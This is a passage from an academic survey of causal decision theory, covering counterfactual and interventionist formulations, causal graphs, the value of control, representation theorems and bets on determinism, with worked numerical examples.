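The act no longer appears on the right-hand side, so all acts have equal value. At the other extreme, she could use a single state that covers every possibility. Her credence in that state is 1, so the rule reduces to $V(A)$, the value EDT assigns to the act. The formula alone is therefore not causal. Lewis makes it causal by admitting only dependency hypotheses as states.

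Sobel and Joyce avoid the problem by summing over individual worlds, so that the agent has no states to choose. She can still group the worlds for convenience, in any way she likes:

$$\sum_w \mathrm{Cr}^A(w)\,V(w) = \sum_S \mathrm{Cr}^A(S)\,V^A(S)$$

Here $V^A(S)$ is the average value of the worlds in $S$, weighted by her credences imaged on $A$. With winning and losing as states, imaging on "heads" correctly gives winning a probability of 0.6, and imaging on "tails" correctly gives it 0.4. If an act and a state together determine everything she cares about, $V^A(S)$ is the utility of that outcome. This is why *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* can use the double-stroke formula with any states that are detailed enough, including the outcomes themselves.

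An agent who follows Joyce can use convenient states without first finding the right hypotheses, as Lewis requires, but she has to know how to image.

### Effects or counterfactual outcomes

People often summarise causal decision theory as favouring acts with good effects. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that a better theory, which he calls "counterfactual decision theory", evaluates an act by the outcomes that would occur if the agent performed it, whether or not the act would cause them.

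A variation on the grower's problem shows how effects and counterfactual outcomes can differ. Suppose that pests are certain to destroy her crop unless it is sprayed, and that her neighbour will spray it for free if she does not. If she sprays, she causes the crop to survive, an effect worth far more than the spray. But the neighbour would have saved it anyway, so she ends up with 9 if she sprays and 10 if she doesn't. She should therefore leave the spraying to the neighbour.

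Gallow agrees that counterfactual outcomes are what matter, but replies that causal decision theorists have always said so. Hedden's preferred formula is the one Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper proposed. Lewis built his dependency hypotheses out of counterfactuals, and Joyce wrote that to evaluate an act is "to ask what would happen were it to be done." For chancy cases, Hedden suggests hypotheses that describe, as specifically as possible, whatever is counterfactually independent of the choice. Gallow shows that each of these hypotheses is equivalent to a list of counterfactuals, one for each act, of the form "if the agent did this act, the hypothesis would be true." Hedden's hypotheses are therefore much like Lewis's.

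Gallow's reply is convincing about the history, and it makes Hedden's proposal largely a matter of what to call the theory. Which counterfactuals to use is still a substantive question. Lewis used ordinary English counterfactuals, read in the standard way. Skyrms stipulated that his counterfactuals hold fixed everything the agent's choice does not causally influence, and later theories based on interventions do the same. A counterfactual theory that adopts this stipulation to deal with Dorst's zoo still depends on causal facts.

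### A test from quantum physics

When a causalist applies any of these rules to Newcomb's problem, she assumes that the true dependency hypothesis accounts for every correlation between her act and things she cannot influence. Once we know the hypothesis, the act should tell us nothing more about them:

$$P(O \mid A \wedge K) = P(O \mid K) \quad \text{for any } O \text{ outside the agent's influence}$$

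Philosophers say that $K$ *screens off* the act from $O$. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, points out that physicists have tested a very similar assumption. In a *local hidden variable* theory, earlier facts explain the correlations between distant measurements. These facts are independent of which measurements are chosen, and they screen off each result from what happens far away. John Bell proved in 1964 that such theories limit how strong the correlations can be, and experiments routinely find correlations above that limit.

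Cavalcanti turns this into a game. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of sealed boxes, and Charlie, in Brisbane, has a matching row. Each box has a red and a green button. Pressing one releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1, and destroys the other marble. Alice and Charlie press their buttons simultaneously, so no signal can pass between the boxes. For each pair of boxes, the host multiplies the two numbers, and he then averages the products for each combination of colours. With $a$ for Alice's marbles, $b$ for Charlie's, and subscripts for red and green, he calculates

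$$F = \langle a_r b_r \rangle + \langle a_r b_g \rangle + \langle a_g b_r \rangle - \langle a_g b_g \rangle$$

Alice wins a million dollars if $F$ is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can also decline to play and take a thousand dollars. Almost everyone who has played has won.

Suppose that both marbles are already in each box. For a single pair of boxes, the four products combine to

$$a_r(b_r + b_g) + a_g(b_r - b_g)$$

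If Charlie's two marbles match, the right-hand bracket is 0 and the left-hand one is 2 or −2. If they differ, it is the other way round. The total is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average over all the boxes cannot exceed 2. If the marbles are unrelated to the choice of buttons, $F$ cannot exceed 2 either, apart from chance variation. The host explains that they are related, because whoever made the boxes foresaw which buttons the players would press and chose the marbles to suit.

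Alice follows CDT. She cannot affect the marbles, so she gives them the same probabilities whichever buttons she considers pressing. She calculates that $F$ will be at most about 2 and takes the thousand dollars. Past winners do not change her mind, because the host's story already explains why they won.

Pairs of entangled particles produce the same statistics as boxes that work by foresight, which nobody can build, with $F$ close to $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. Cavalcanti says that a standard optics laboratory could stage the game. How a causalist should bet depends on how she explains the correlations. If she thinks that measuring one particle influences the distant one, she counts the distant result as within her influence, and CDT lets her rely on the quantum predictions. If she thinks that some earlier cause fixes the results and is correlated with the choice of measurements, CDT requires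 her to ignore that correlation and bet against quantum mechanics. For suitable stakes, even a small credence in this second explanation is enough for CDT to require that bet. Cavalcanti concludes that either CDT is wrong or it matters in practice which of the two explanations an agent accepts, although both predict the same results.

Alice's refusal differs from taking both boxes, though a causalist could say it is no stranger. Taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor has done, whereas playing is better for Alice if the marbles suit her buttons and worse if they do not. Her refusal therefore depends on her having no idea which buttons she will press. If she had settled on a list of buttons and was confident she would follow it, she would also be confident that the marbles suited the list, and playing would have the higher expected utility under Lewis's rule. She would also have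 reason to play if a machine picked the buttons, since CDT disregards only the correlation between the marbles and her own act.

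## Interventions, causal graphs and preferences

Every version of causal decision theory requires the agent to know something about causes before she can calculate. Judea Pearl and others developed diagrams for recording that knowledge, with rules for working out what would happen if someone changed part of the system from outside.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The arrows may not form a loop. Suppose again that growers with good soil are keener on spraying. The graph then has arrows from soil to spraying, from soil to survival, and from spraying to survival. The variables with arrows into a node are its *parents*, and a *directed path* is a route that follows the arrows forwards.

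A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, follow Pearl in putting all the randomness into *exogenous* variables, which stand for whatever the model leaves out. Every other variable $V$ is then a deterministic function of its parents and its own exogenous variable:

$$V = f_V(\mathrm{Pa}_V, \varepsilon_V)$$

A full set of values for the exogenous variables plays the role of one of Savage's states, because the equations determine the values of all the other variables once we add the act.

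Pearl's *do-operator* represents an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside. To apply $do(A = a)$, we replace the equation for $A$ with the constant $a$ and leave every other equation unchanged. An intervention on spraying removes the arrow from soil to spraying, because soil no longer affects who sprays. The expression $P(O \mid do(A = a))$ is the probability of $O$ in the altered model.

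We can now define influence as a difference between two interventions. The act $A$ influences the outcome $O$ if, for some acts $a$ and $b$ and some value $o$,

$$P(O = o \mid do(A = a)) \ne P(O = o \mid do(A = b))$$

On this reading, the grower's $p_1$ is the probability of survival given $do(\text{spray})$, and her $p_0$ is the probability given $do(\text{don't spray})$.

### Adjusting for a common cause

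The grower may have no experimental results, only records of what other growers did and how their crops fared. If the records also describe the soil, she can still calculate the effect of spraying.

With soil $Z$, spraying $A$ and survival $O$, the graph lets us write the probability of any combination as a product with one factor per variable:

$$P(z, a, o) = P(z)\,P(a \mid z)\,P(o \mid a, z)$$

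An intervention on $A$ replaces the process that used to produce it, so the factor $P(a \mid z)$ drops out. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use this rule, the *truncated factorisation*, to define what makes a graph causal: the rule has to give the right answer for every intervention. Summing over the kinds of soil gives the *adjustment formula*:

$$P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(o \mid a, z)$$

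The ordinary conditional probability differs only in its weights:

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_z P(z \mid a)\,P(o \mid a, z)$$

Conditioning uses the share of good soil among growers who spray, while adjusting uses the share among all growers. In the example of the useless spray, crops survive with probability 0.8 on good soil and 0.2 on poor soil, whether or not they are sprayed. If 80 per cent of growers who spray have good soil, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't, crops survive 68 per cent of the time with the spray and 32 per cent without it. Adjusting for soil, which is good on half of all farms, gives 50 per cent for both. The same formula gives the true effect of exercise from the misleading rates of disease among people with and without the gene.

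The formula requires adjusting for a variable that the act does not affect. Suppose the spray works only by killing pests, and the grower adjusts for whether her crop had pests *after* spraying. The spray makes no further difference among crops with pests or among crops without them, so she would wrongly conclude that spraying does nothing.

Dawid obtains results of this kind without giving the arrows any causal meaning of their own. He adds a *regime indicator*, a variable with one value for "everybody sprays", one for "nobody sprays" and one for "growers please themselves". The adjustment formula follows from two assumptions: the distribution of soil is the same in all three regimes, and so is the probability of survival given the soil and whether the grower sprayed. The records come entirely from the regime in which growers please themselves, so we need other grounds for claiming that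 these probabilities would stay the same under an intervention.

### Paths from the act to the outcome

An agent can often rule out influence from the graph alone. If there is no directed path from $A$ to $O$, $A$ does not influence $O$ in any model with that graph.

To prove this, call a variable an *ancestor* of $O$ if a directed path leads from it to $O$. We can calculate $O$ from the exogenous variables using only its own equation and those of its ancestors. The intervention $do(A = a)$ changes only the equation for $A$. If $A$ is not an ancestor of $O$, the calculation doesn't use that equation, so $O$ has the same value whichever act we choose. This holds for every setting of the exogenous variables, so $O$ is unresponsive to the act, which is more than the definition of influence requires.

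In Newcomb's problem, some feature of the agent affects both her choice and the predictor's forecast. No directed path runs from her choice to the million, so her choice does not influence it, although the two are correlated.

If there *is* a directed path from $A$ to $O$, then $A$ influences $O$ in some models with that graph. In one such model, every variable has two possible values, 0 and 1, and each variable after $A$ on the path equals the one before it, regardless of everything else. Then $do(A = 1)$ makes $O$ equal to 1 and $do(A = 0)$ makes it 0. But $A$ does not influence $O$ in other models with the same graph, such as one in which $O$ does not depend on any of its parents.

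Requiring the variable at each arrow's tip to depend on the one at its tail doesn't guarantee that an act with a path to an outcome changes the outcome's probability. In the coin bet, the call and the coin each have an arrow to winning, and each matters in every state. The probability of winning is still ½ under both $do(\text{heads})$ and $do(\text{tails})$. So a path shows only that influence is possible, whereas a missing path rules it out.

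### Two paths that cancel

An act's influence can also disappear when two of its effects offset each other. Suppose spraying lowers the probability of a pest attack from 0.4 to 0.2, but scorches the leaves with probability 0.25. Pest attacks and scorching occur independently, each kills the crop, and nothing else does.

| | Pest attack | Scorching | Crop survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $do(\text{spray})$ | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 |
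| $do(\text{don't spray})$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

Spraying influences pests and scorching but not survival. Even a perfect randomised trial would show no difference in survival. The grower should not spray, because spraying gives her 5 and not spraying gives her 6.

The two paths still matter if she can separate them. A shade cloth that prevented scorching would raise the value of spraying to 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so she should be willing to pay up to 1 for the cloth. Someone who knew only that spraying leaves survival unchanged would see no reason to buy it.

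In this case the influence disappears only when the probability of scorching is exactly 0.25, and it returns at 0.24 or 0.26. Richens and Everitt exclude such coincidences from their theorem because the numbers that produce them have *measure zero*, just as a line has no area within a plane. Excluding them is reasonable for soil and pests, which nobody has tuned, but less reasonable for systems built to cancel disturbances. For example, opening a window in winter may have no influence on the temperature of a room with a good thermostat, because the heating makes up for the lost heat.

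An act can also influence an outcome without affecting the agent's choice. In an example from Richens and Everitt, a variable changes only the spread of the possible utilities around their average, so an agent who maximises expected utility has no reason to care about it.

### What an influence diagram leaves out

Decision analysts used influence diagrams for years before Pearl's work. These diagrams look like causal graphs, but their arrows into outcomes have a different meaning. To draw one, the analyst lists the variables in some order. For each variable, she looks for a set of earlier variables, the decision included, that makes it probabilistically independent of the other earlier ones, and draws arrows from that set to the variable.

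The direction of an arrow can therefore depend on the order she happened to choose. As Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, point out, we can always factor a joint probability in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ fits the left-hand product, and an arrow from $Y$ to $X$ fits the right-hand one.

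Heckerman and Shachter show that such diagrams can have too many arrows as well as too few. The earlier diagram that omits the coin lacks an arrow from the call to winning. In the doctor's problem, if a gene affects both how patients react to advice and how they react to the drug, a diagram that leaves out the gene needs an extra arrow from advice to recovery, besides the one from treatment to recovery, even though the advice affects recovery only through the treatment.

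The diagram is still good enough for choosing a recommendation, but it would mislead the doctor about what would happen if she secretly gave the drug to a patient who had refused it.

### Atomic interventions and canonical form

Pearl's operator assumes that someone can set a variable without affecting anything else except through that variable. Heckerman and Shachter object that we need causal knowledge to recognise such an intervention. Their example is a person who becomes wealthy by receiving a large sum of money that he knows is stolen. If he doesn't care where money comes from, the gift is an intervention on his wealth alone. If he does care, the gift affects his happiness directly as well as through his wealth, so it is a poor guide to the effects of wealth.

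They therefore define the idea instead of assuming it. A decision is a *direct intervention* on $X$ if $X$ is responsive to the decision and every other variable is unresponsive to it in states limited by $X$. A direct intervention is an *atomic intervention* if its options are to leave $X$ alone or to set $X$ to any one of its values.

Suppose the doctor pays the patient to take the drug. A small payment is a direct intervention on taking it. A large one may not be, because the patient could spend the money on better health care. Giving him the drug without his knowledge is a direct intervention if the drug has a real effect and no placebo effect, but not if it works only as a placebo.

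Some pairs of atomic interventions exclude each other. Suppose a cylinder of gas has a movable lid. Placing weights on the lid sets the pressure, which then determines the volume, so pressure is a cause of volume with respect to that intervention. If the lid is instead fixed at a certain height, this sets the volume and the pressure follows, so volume is a cause of pressure with respect to fixing the lid.

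Heckerman and Shachter use atomic interventions to repair the influence diagram. They introduce *mapping variables*, which represent how one variable would respond to others. One represents how the patient would respond to advice, with the values "complier", "defier", "always taker" and "never taker". Another represents whether the drug would help him, hurt him, or make no difference because he would recover or stay ill regardless. A diagram is in *canonical form* if every outcome variable that responds to a decision lies on a directed path from a decision, and every outcome variable on such a path is a deterministic function of its parents.

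The doctor's uncertainty now lies entirely in variables that her decision doesn't affect. Her advice and the patient's type determine whether he takes the drug. Whether he takes it and how he responds to it determine whether he recovers. The diagram no longer includes the superfluous arrow from advice to recovery. If the gene links the two mapping variables, the diagram shows that link directly. The mapping variables resemble Lewis's dependency hypotheses because they specify how the outcome depends on the act, and the act does not alter them.

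The repair requires a larger set of states. If a patient takes the drug whatever the doctor advises, and recovers, the drug may have helped or he may have recovered anyway. No recommendation could separate these two cases, so Savage's states put them in a single row. The mapping variable for the drug is well defined only if we add an atomic intervention on taking it, such as a decision to administer or withhold it. This splits each of the four rows for always takers and never takers in two, so the doctor's 12 possible states become 16.

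If every outcome variable has an atomic intervention and there are no other decisions, canonical form reduces to Pearl's equations, with mapping variables in place of his exogenous ones. The exogenous variables then have a definite meaning, because they specify how each variable would respond to its causes. Canonical form also allows mapping variables to be correlated, which can reduce the number of probabilities required. In a version of the doctor's problem that includes the gene, it requires 13 probabilities, while Pearl's form requires 31.

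### Choosing by interventions

*Interventionist decision theory* puts the do-operator into the expected utility formula:

$$EU_{do}(A) = \sum_i P(O_i \mid do(A))\,U(O_i)$$

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed this understanding of causal decision theory in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994). In Newcomb's problem, intervening on the choice removes the arrow to it from whatever the predictor detected. The million is then equally likely under both acts, so the formula recommends taking both boxes.

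Meek and Glymour thought that, on this account, evidentialists and causalists would share a rule of choice, maximising conditional expected utility, and disagree only about how acts come about. The evidentialist conditions on the act, and the causalist on an intervention that produces it. Christopher Hitchcock (2016) later extended the approach to stranger cases, including crystal balls and time travellers.

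An agent may not know which causal model is right. Reuben Stern (2017) proposed a variant of Lewis's rule in which causal hypotheses of this kind serve as the dependency hypotheses. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues likewise let a decision maker hold beliefs about a family of causal models. If $\mathrm{Cr}(M)$ is her credence in model $M$, the value of an act is

$$EU_{do}(A) = \sum_M \mathrm{Cr}(M) \sum_i P_M(O_i \mid do(A))\,U(O_i)$$

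Each model's weight is the same for every act, as in Lewis's rule. The agent gains a practical way to construct the hypotheses, since she can draw a graph of the few variables she cares about without specifying everything about how the world depends on her.

### May an agent treat her own act as an intervention?

An intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. An agent's choice has causes too, so it is not obvious that she may treat it as an intervention.

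One argument in favour is that treating one's acts as evidence can lead to delusion. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) compares two ways of updating beliefs about an unknown fact $\theta$ after performing an act $a$ and observing a result $o$:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid a, \theta)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid a, \theta)$$

The do-operator removes the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, so the agent learns nothing from her act itself, only from its results. For example, suppose a novice has watched experts choose between two boxes, one of which holds a prize. The experts know where it is and choose correctly 90 per cent of the time. The novice has no idea and picks the left box at random. If she then treats her choice as if an expert had made it, she will be 90 per cent confident that the prize is on the left, when she should still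 be only 50 per cent confident.

The novice is deluded because her choice has nothing to do with where the prize is. But the agent in Newcomb's problem believes that the predictor is right about people like her, so she can't treat her choice as unrelated to the million, and the factor that the do-operator removes contains real information. The argument shows that *some* acts are interventions as far as the agent knows, but it doesn't extend to the cases where the two schools disagree.

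Taking "intervention" literally also raises a problem. If something cut the agent's choice off from its usual causes, it would also cut the choice off from whatever the predictor relied on, and his forecast would be right only by luck. The agent therefore cannot consistently believe both that he is 99 per cent reliable about this particular choice and that the choice is literally an intervention.

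A causalist can reply that she doesn't believe any such thing. She uses the do-operator to work out what her act would cause, and she doesn't need a theory of where the act came from. Similarly, we can work out what a falling branch would do to a greenhouse by supposing that it falls, whatever makes branches fall. I find this reply persuasive as a defence of the calculation, but accepting it means giving up Meek and Glymour's diagnosis. Two people can agree about the whole graph, including the causes of the choice, and still disagree about whether to choose by $P(O \mid do(A))$ or by $P(O \mid A)$, so their disagreement is about the decision rule.

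*Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) raises a related puzzle about how an agent could recognise her own interventions. After an intervention, the variable is independent of its earlier causes, but she may be unable to tell whether it was already independent of them. The philosopher Huw Price, quoted in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020), holds that the notion of intervention is "ineliminably perspectival", meaning that it belongs to the standpoint of someone deliberating. If he is right, she need not show that an outside observer could classify her act as an intervention, but it would not follow that she should disregard the evidence her act provides.

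An agent who accepts the do-operator still has to be careful about which variable she sets. The smoker's probability of cancer was 0.20 if she continued and 0.05 if she quit, and quitting was better, at −10 against −20. But perhaps she can only decide to *try*, and only 30 per cent of attempts succeed. Suppose success is unrelated to her susceptibility and an attempt lowers her utility by 5 whether or not it succeeds. Her probability of cancer if she tries is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.155, so trying is worth −15.5 − 5 = −20.5, slightly worse than continuing. The decision node should be the attempt, and quitting should be an outcome that the attempt influences.

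### The value of control

Besides asking whether her act influences an outcome, an agent may want to know which variables would be worth influencing. Ross Shachter and David Heckerman define the *value of control* of a variable as the most she should pay a wizard to control it for her. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes this definition.

Without a forecast, the woman in the umbrella example takes her umbrella and gets −0.1 for the inconvenience of carrying it. If a wizard kept the sky clear, she could leave it at home and get 0. Control of the rain is therefore worth 0.1 to her, slightly more than the 0.07 a perfect forecast is worth.

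Everitt and colleagues give a test for the value of control that needs only the graph. They first remove every arrow into the decision from an observation that could not help the agent choose. A variable has positive value of control in some model with the original graph if and only if the remaining arrows include a directed path from it to the agent's utility. The first step deals with cases like a horoscope that the woman reads before going out. The horoscope could affect what she does, and so how wet she gets, but if it has no connection with the weather, she would gain nothing by having it rewritten.

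The woman cannot influence the rain, however useful a wizard would be. The 2019 paper argues that an incentive should help predict behaviour, so it should apply only to variables the agent can influence. Everitt and colleagues call the refined notion an *instrumental control incentive*. A graph allows such an incentive on a variable $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to utility that passes through $X$.

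Their definition uses a *nested counterfactual*. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under act $d$, while everything else followed from her actual act. She has the incentive if, under every optimal policy, some $d$ makes the expected value of $U_{X_d}$ different from her actual expected utility.

This lets us separate the two cancelling paths. The grower's best choice was not to spray, which gave her 6. If the pests alone behaved as they would after spraying, her crop would survive with probability 0.8 and she would get 8. If the scorching alone were as it would be after spraying, survival would fall to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and she would get 4.5. She therefore has an instrumental control incentive on both variables, although spraying has no influence on survival and she does not spray. The criterion identifies the variables through which her decision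 matters to her, but it isn't enough to predict what she will do.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) comes closer to the grower's actual reasons. It counts an outcome as intended if it explains why the agent chose one policy over the alternatives she had. Once the grower has the shade cloth, she sprays in order to reduce the pests, because if they were going to be reduced anyway, she would skip the spray and save its cost. Without the cloth, she doesn't spray and doesn't intend to reduce the pests.

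Everitt and colleagues intended these tests for AI systems. In their example, a program picks posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect his opinions, and his opinions affect his clicks, so the graph allows the program an incentive to change his opinions. The test requires the correct graph but no knowledge of how the program works inside.

### Decisions that leave the world alone

Richens and Everitt call a decision problem *unmediated* when the decision affects no variable that in turn affects utility. The umbrella problem is unmediated, which fits Joyce's picture, in which the agent chooses the row and the world determines the column. The grower's problem is mediated, since she sprays to affect the crop. An unmediated problem contains no instrumental control incentives, because such an incentive requires a path from the decision to utility through another variable.

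For these problems, Richens and Everitt prove that an agent who copes with enough changes in her environment must have learned its causal structure. Suppose we know her utilities and what she would do after various interventions on the environment, and after random mixtures of them. If her choices are always optimal, they determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect her utility, in almost all unmediated problems where the best choice depends on the environment.

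We look for the point where she changes her mind. Suppose the woman knows the probability of rain, $r$, but we don't, and she leaves her umbrella at home. We tell her that a machine will make it rain with probability $q$ and will otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now $q + (1 - q)r$, and she should take the umbrella once this exceeds 0.1. If she switches when $q$ reaches about 0.053, we can infer that $r$ is 0.05. With more variables, mixtures of interventions also reveal which variables affect which. If her choices fall slightly short of the best, we recover an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

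The result is striking, but its bearing on our question is limited because it concerns an agent's knowledge of things that her decision does *not* influence. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents whose acts change the state of their environment, and varies their goals instead of their surroundings. An agent who can achieve a wide enough range of goals over several steps must have learned how likely each act is to lead from one state to another, but she needn't know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent who looks only one step ahead can choose optimally without learning these probabilities. Similarly, the grower can make the right choice if she knows only that spraying raises the chance of survival by more than a tenth.

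### Reading causal beliefs from preferences

Savage showed that an agent's preferences between acts, if they meet certain axioms, reveal a probability and a utility. Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, prove a similar theorem in which the agent's preferences also reveal a causal model.

Their example is the US Federal Reserve, which can set interest rates high or low. A high rate keeps inflation low, but it lowers employment unless the economy is growing fast. The Fed gains 2 units of utility if employment is high and loses 1 if inflation is high.

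| | Fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Set a high rate | low inflation, high employment (2) | low inflation, low employment (0) |
| Set a low rate | high inflation, high employment (1) | high inflation, high employment (1) |

If the probability of fast growth is $g$, a high rate is worth $2g$ and a low rate is worth 1, so the Fed should choose a high rate when $g$ is above ½. The Fed would do better with the conditional act "set a high rate if growth is fast and a low rate otherwise", which is worth $1 + g$.

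Halpern and Piermont reverse this reasoning. They start with a ranking of all such acts, conditional ones included, and look for beliefs that would explain it. The key is indifference to a further intervention. Suppose that, in a given situation, the Fed is indifferent between setting a high rate and setting a high rate *while also* forcing inflation to be low. The natural explanation is that it expects a high rate to make inflation low anyway. (It might also not care about inflation, which causes trouble below.)

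Five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a ranking to come from a causal model without loops, a probability over the exogenous variables and a utility:

1. *Cancellation.* Take two lists of acts that would call for the same interventions, equally often, in every situation. The agent may not prefer one list to the other item by item. For example, "high if growth is fast, otherwise low" and "low if growth is fast, otherwise high" together call for one high rate and one low rate in every situation, as do "high" and "low". So if she likes the conditional act that starts with "high" at least as much as a high rate, she must like a low rate at least as much as the other conditional act.
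2. *Model uniqueness.* Once the exogenous variables are given, she takes at most one assignment of values to the other variables seriously.
3. *Definiteness.* After any intervention, each remaining variable has some value that she would be indifferent to having set by a further intervention.
4. *Centeredness.* Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
5. *Recursivity.* The relation "affects", as her preferences reveal it, contains no loops.

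The cancellation axiom yields the probability and the utility, and the other axioms yield the causal structure. Some of the axioms are stronger than they look. Centeredness fails for someone who thinks that intervening itself has effects, as when a patient responds to the attention rather than the drug. Schenone's *Causality* (2018), which approaches causation through conditional independence, has a similar axiom, that an intervention matters only through the value it sets. Recursivity rules out the cylinder of gas if the agent has preferences about both the weights and the fixed lid.

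Halpern and Piermont show that an agent can express doubt about how the economy works by using an additional exogenous variable as a switch, even though model uniqueness seems to forbid such doubt. If the Fed is unsure whether interest rates affect inflation, the switch's setting determines whether they do. This works only if the theorist is free to add variables.

An agent's preferences may not determine a unique causal model, because her indifference can hide her beliefs. Suppose a grower doesn't care whether pests or scorching kill her crop. Her preferences may then show that she expects spraying to kill it, but not whether she expects pests or scorching to be the cause. Halpern and Piermont therefore strengthen definiteness to require that exactly one value of each variable pass the test in every situation she thinks possible. The model is then unique for every setting of the exogenous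 variables to which she gives nonzero probability.

They also claim that this stronger axiom is *necessary* for uniqueness, which appears to be wrong. Suppose interventions have fixed both inflation and employment. The Fed cares about nothing else, so it is indifferent to any further change in the interest rate, and the stronger axiom fails. Yet its other preferences show that the rate affects both inflation and employment. In a model without loops, neither can then affect the rate, so fixing them must leave the rate where it was. The model is therefore unique even though the axiom fails. The published argument for necessity shows that if there are two models the axiom fails, which proves sufficiency again.

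A practical difficulty is that the ranking has to cover interventions nobody can perform. The Fed cannot set employment directly, but the theorem requires the Fed to rank that intervention. Heckerman and Shachter's account of the gene has the same drawback. In *Subjective Causality*, an earlier version, Halpern and Piermont (2024) add that the order of simple interventions makes no difference in a causal model, but it can in Lewis's account of counterfactuals, because moving to one possible world may change which others are closest.

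The theorem also assumes that the agent ranks her acts as interventions. An evidentialist facing a Newcomb predictor who is never wrong prefers taking one box to taking both. She is also indifferent between taking one box and taking one box while somebody guarantees that the million is inside, since she is certain of finding it there anyway. By Halpern and Piermont's test, she counts as believing that taking one box causes the million to be there. She does not believe this, but an observer who knew only her preferences could not tell.

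## When the past and the laws determine the act

If determinism is true, a sufficiently detailed state rules out some acts, so some cells of a decision table describe impossible combinations. Suppose one of the grower's states describes the whole past and all the laws of nature, which together entail that she sprays. The world cannot be in that state if she doesn't spray, so the cell that combines that state with not spraying has no outcome.

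Solomon, in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, explains that this is a difficulty for CDT because the reasoning that leads causalists to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem also gives the grower's impossible cell a positive weight. The expected utility of not spraying is then undefined, since one term in the sum has a weight but no utility. EDT avoids this because $\mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A) = 0$ when the state $S$ rules out the act $A$, so the cell drops out of the sum.

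An agent can usually avoid the problem by using less detailed states. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs a column for rain, but not one for "rain, and the laws determine that she takes her umbrella". The philosopher Arif Ahmed constructed bets in which this is impossible, because the payoff depends on what the past and the laws determine.

### A bet on the past

Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory Is False*, claims that CDT can recommend a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a version in which she must either raise her arm or not. Let $N$ be the proposition that the state of the universe yesterday at noon, together with the actual laws of nature, necessitates that she does *not* raise it. The payoffs are in dollars:

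| | $N$ is true | $N$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | 10 | −1 |
| Don't raise arm | 1 | −10 |

She can't influence what happened yesterday or what the actual laws are. CDT therefore gives $N$ the same weight in both rows. If her credence in $N$ is $n$, the expected utilities are

$$EU_c(\text{raise}) = 10n - (1 - n) = 11n - 1$$

$$EU_c(\text{don't}) = n - 10(1 - n) = 11n - 10$$

Raising her arm is better by 9, whatever $n$ is. But if she is certain of determinism, she is also certain that $N$ is true if and only if she doesn't raise her arm. So she loses 1 if she raises it and wins 1 if she doesn't. EDT gives the two acts these values, and so recommends not raising it.

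Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent should not raise her arm. Raising it is self-undermining, like betting that she is not making that very bet.

A causalist could try to treat this like Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, where she says that the agent would have got more by taking both boxes. Here she would have to say that someone who keeps her arm down and wins 1 would have won 10 by raising it. But for someone who is certain of determinism, winning 10 is impossible unless the laws differ from the actual laws.

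### A bet on the laws

To calculate what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, a causalist needs to know what else would be different. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* takes up a question from the philosopher Cian Dorr. Suppose that determinism is true and that someone did not blink a moment ago. Dorr's question is whether the past or the laws would have been different if she had blinked, and both answers sound strange.

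Lewis answered that the laws would have been slightly different. On his account, the nearest world in which she blinks is just like ours until shortly before the blink, when a small "miracle" (an event that breaks our laws) occurs. Our laws hold again afterwards. This keeps almost all of the past fixed, which is what a causalist needs for Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed's second bet is a problem for that answer. Let $L$ be a deterministic theory, such as a version of Newtonian mechanics, that the agent believes to be the true system of laws. She must affirm $L$ or deny it, and she cares only about saying something true, which is worth 1 to her. Her choice does not influence the laws. If she is 95 per cent confident of $L$, it seems obvious that she should affirm it.

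Suppose she thinks that, if $L$ is true, she is equally likely to affirm or deny it. Suppose also that if $L$ is false, it would still be false whichever she did. With small miracles, her possibilities are:

| What is actually the case | Credence | Value if she affirmed $L$ | Value if she denied $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ is true and she will affirm it | 0.475 | 1 | 1 |
| $L$ is true and she will deny it | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
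| $L$ is false | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, $L$ is true and she is going to affirm it, so denying it would take a miracle. Surprisingly, her denial would then be true, because the miracle would violate $L$ and so make it false. In the middle row, affirming $L$ would take a miracle, so her affirmation would be false.

Affirming $L$ therefore has an expected utility of 0.475 and denying it has 0.525, so CDT recommends denying a theory she is 95 per cent sure of. The margin of 0.05 is her credence that $L$ is false, and it stays the same however confident she is that she will affirm. Kment proves that with small miracles, denying $L$ is never worse than affirming it.

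### Keeping the laws instead

A causalist could instead hold, as Dorr and others do, that if the agent had acted otherwise, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been different. The differences might be tiny, but they would go back through all of history.

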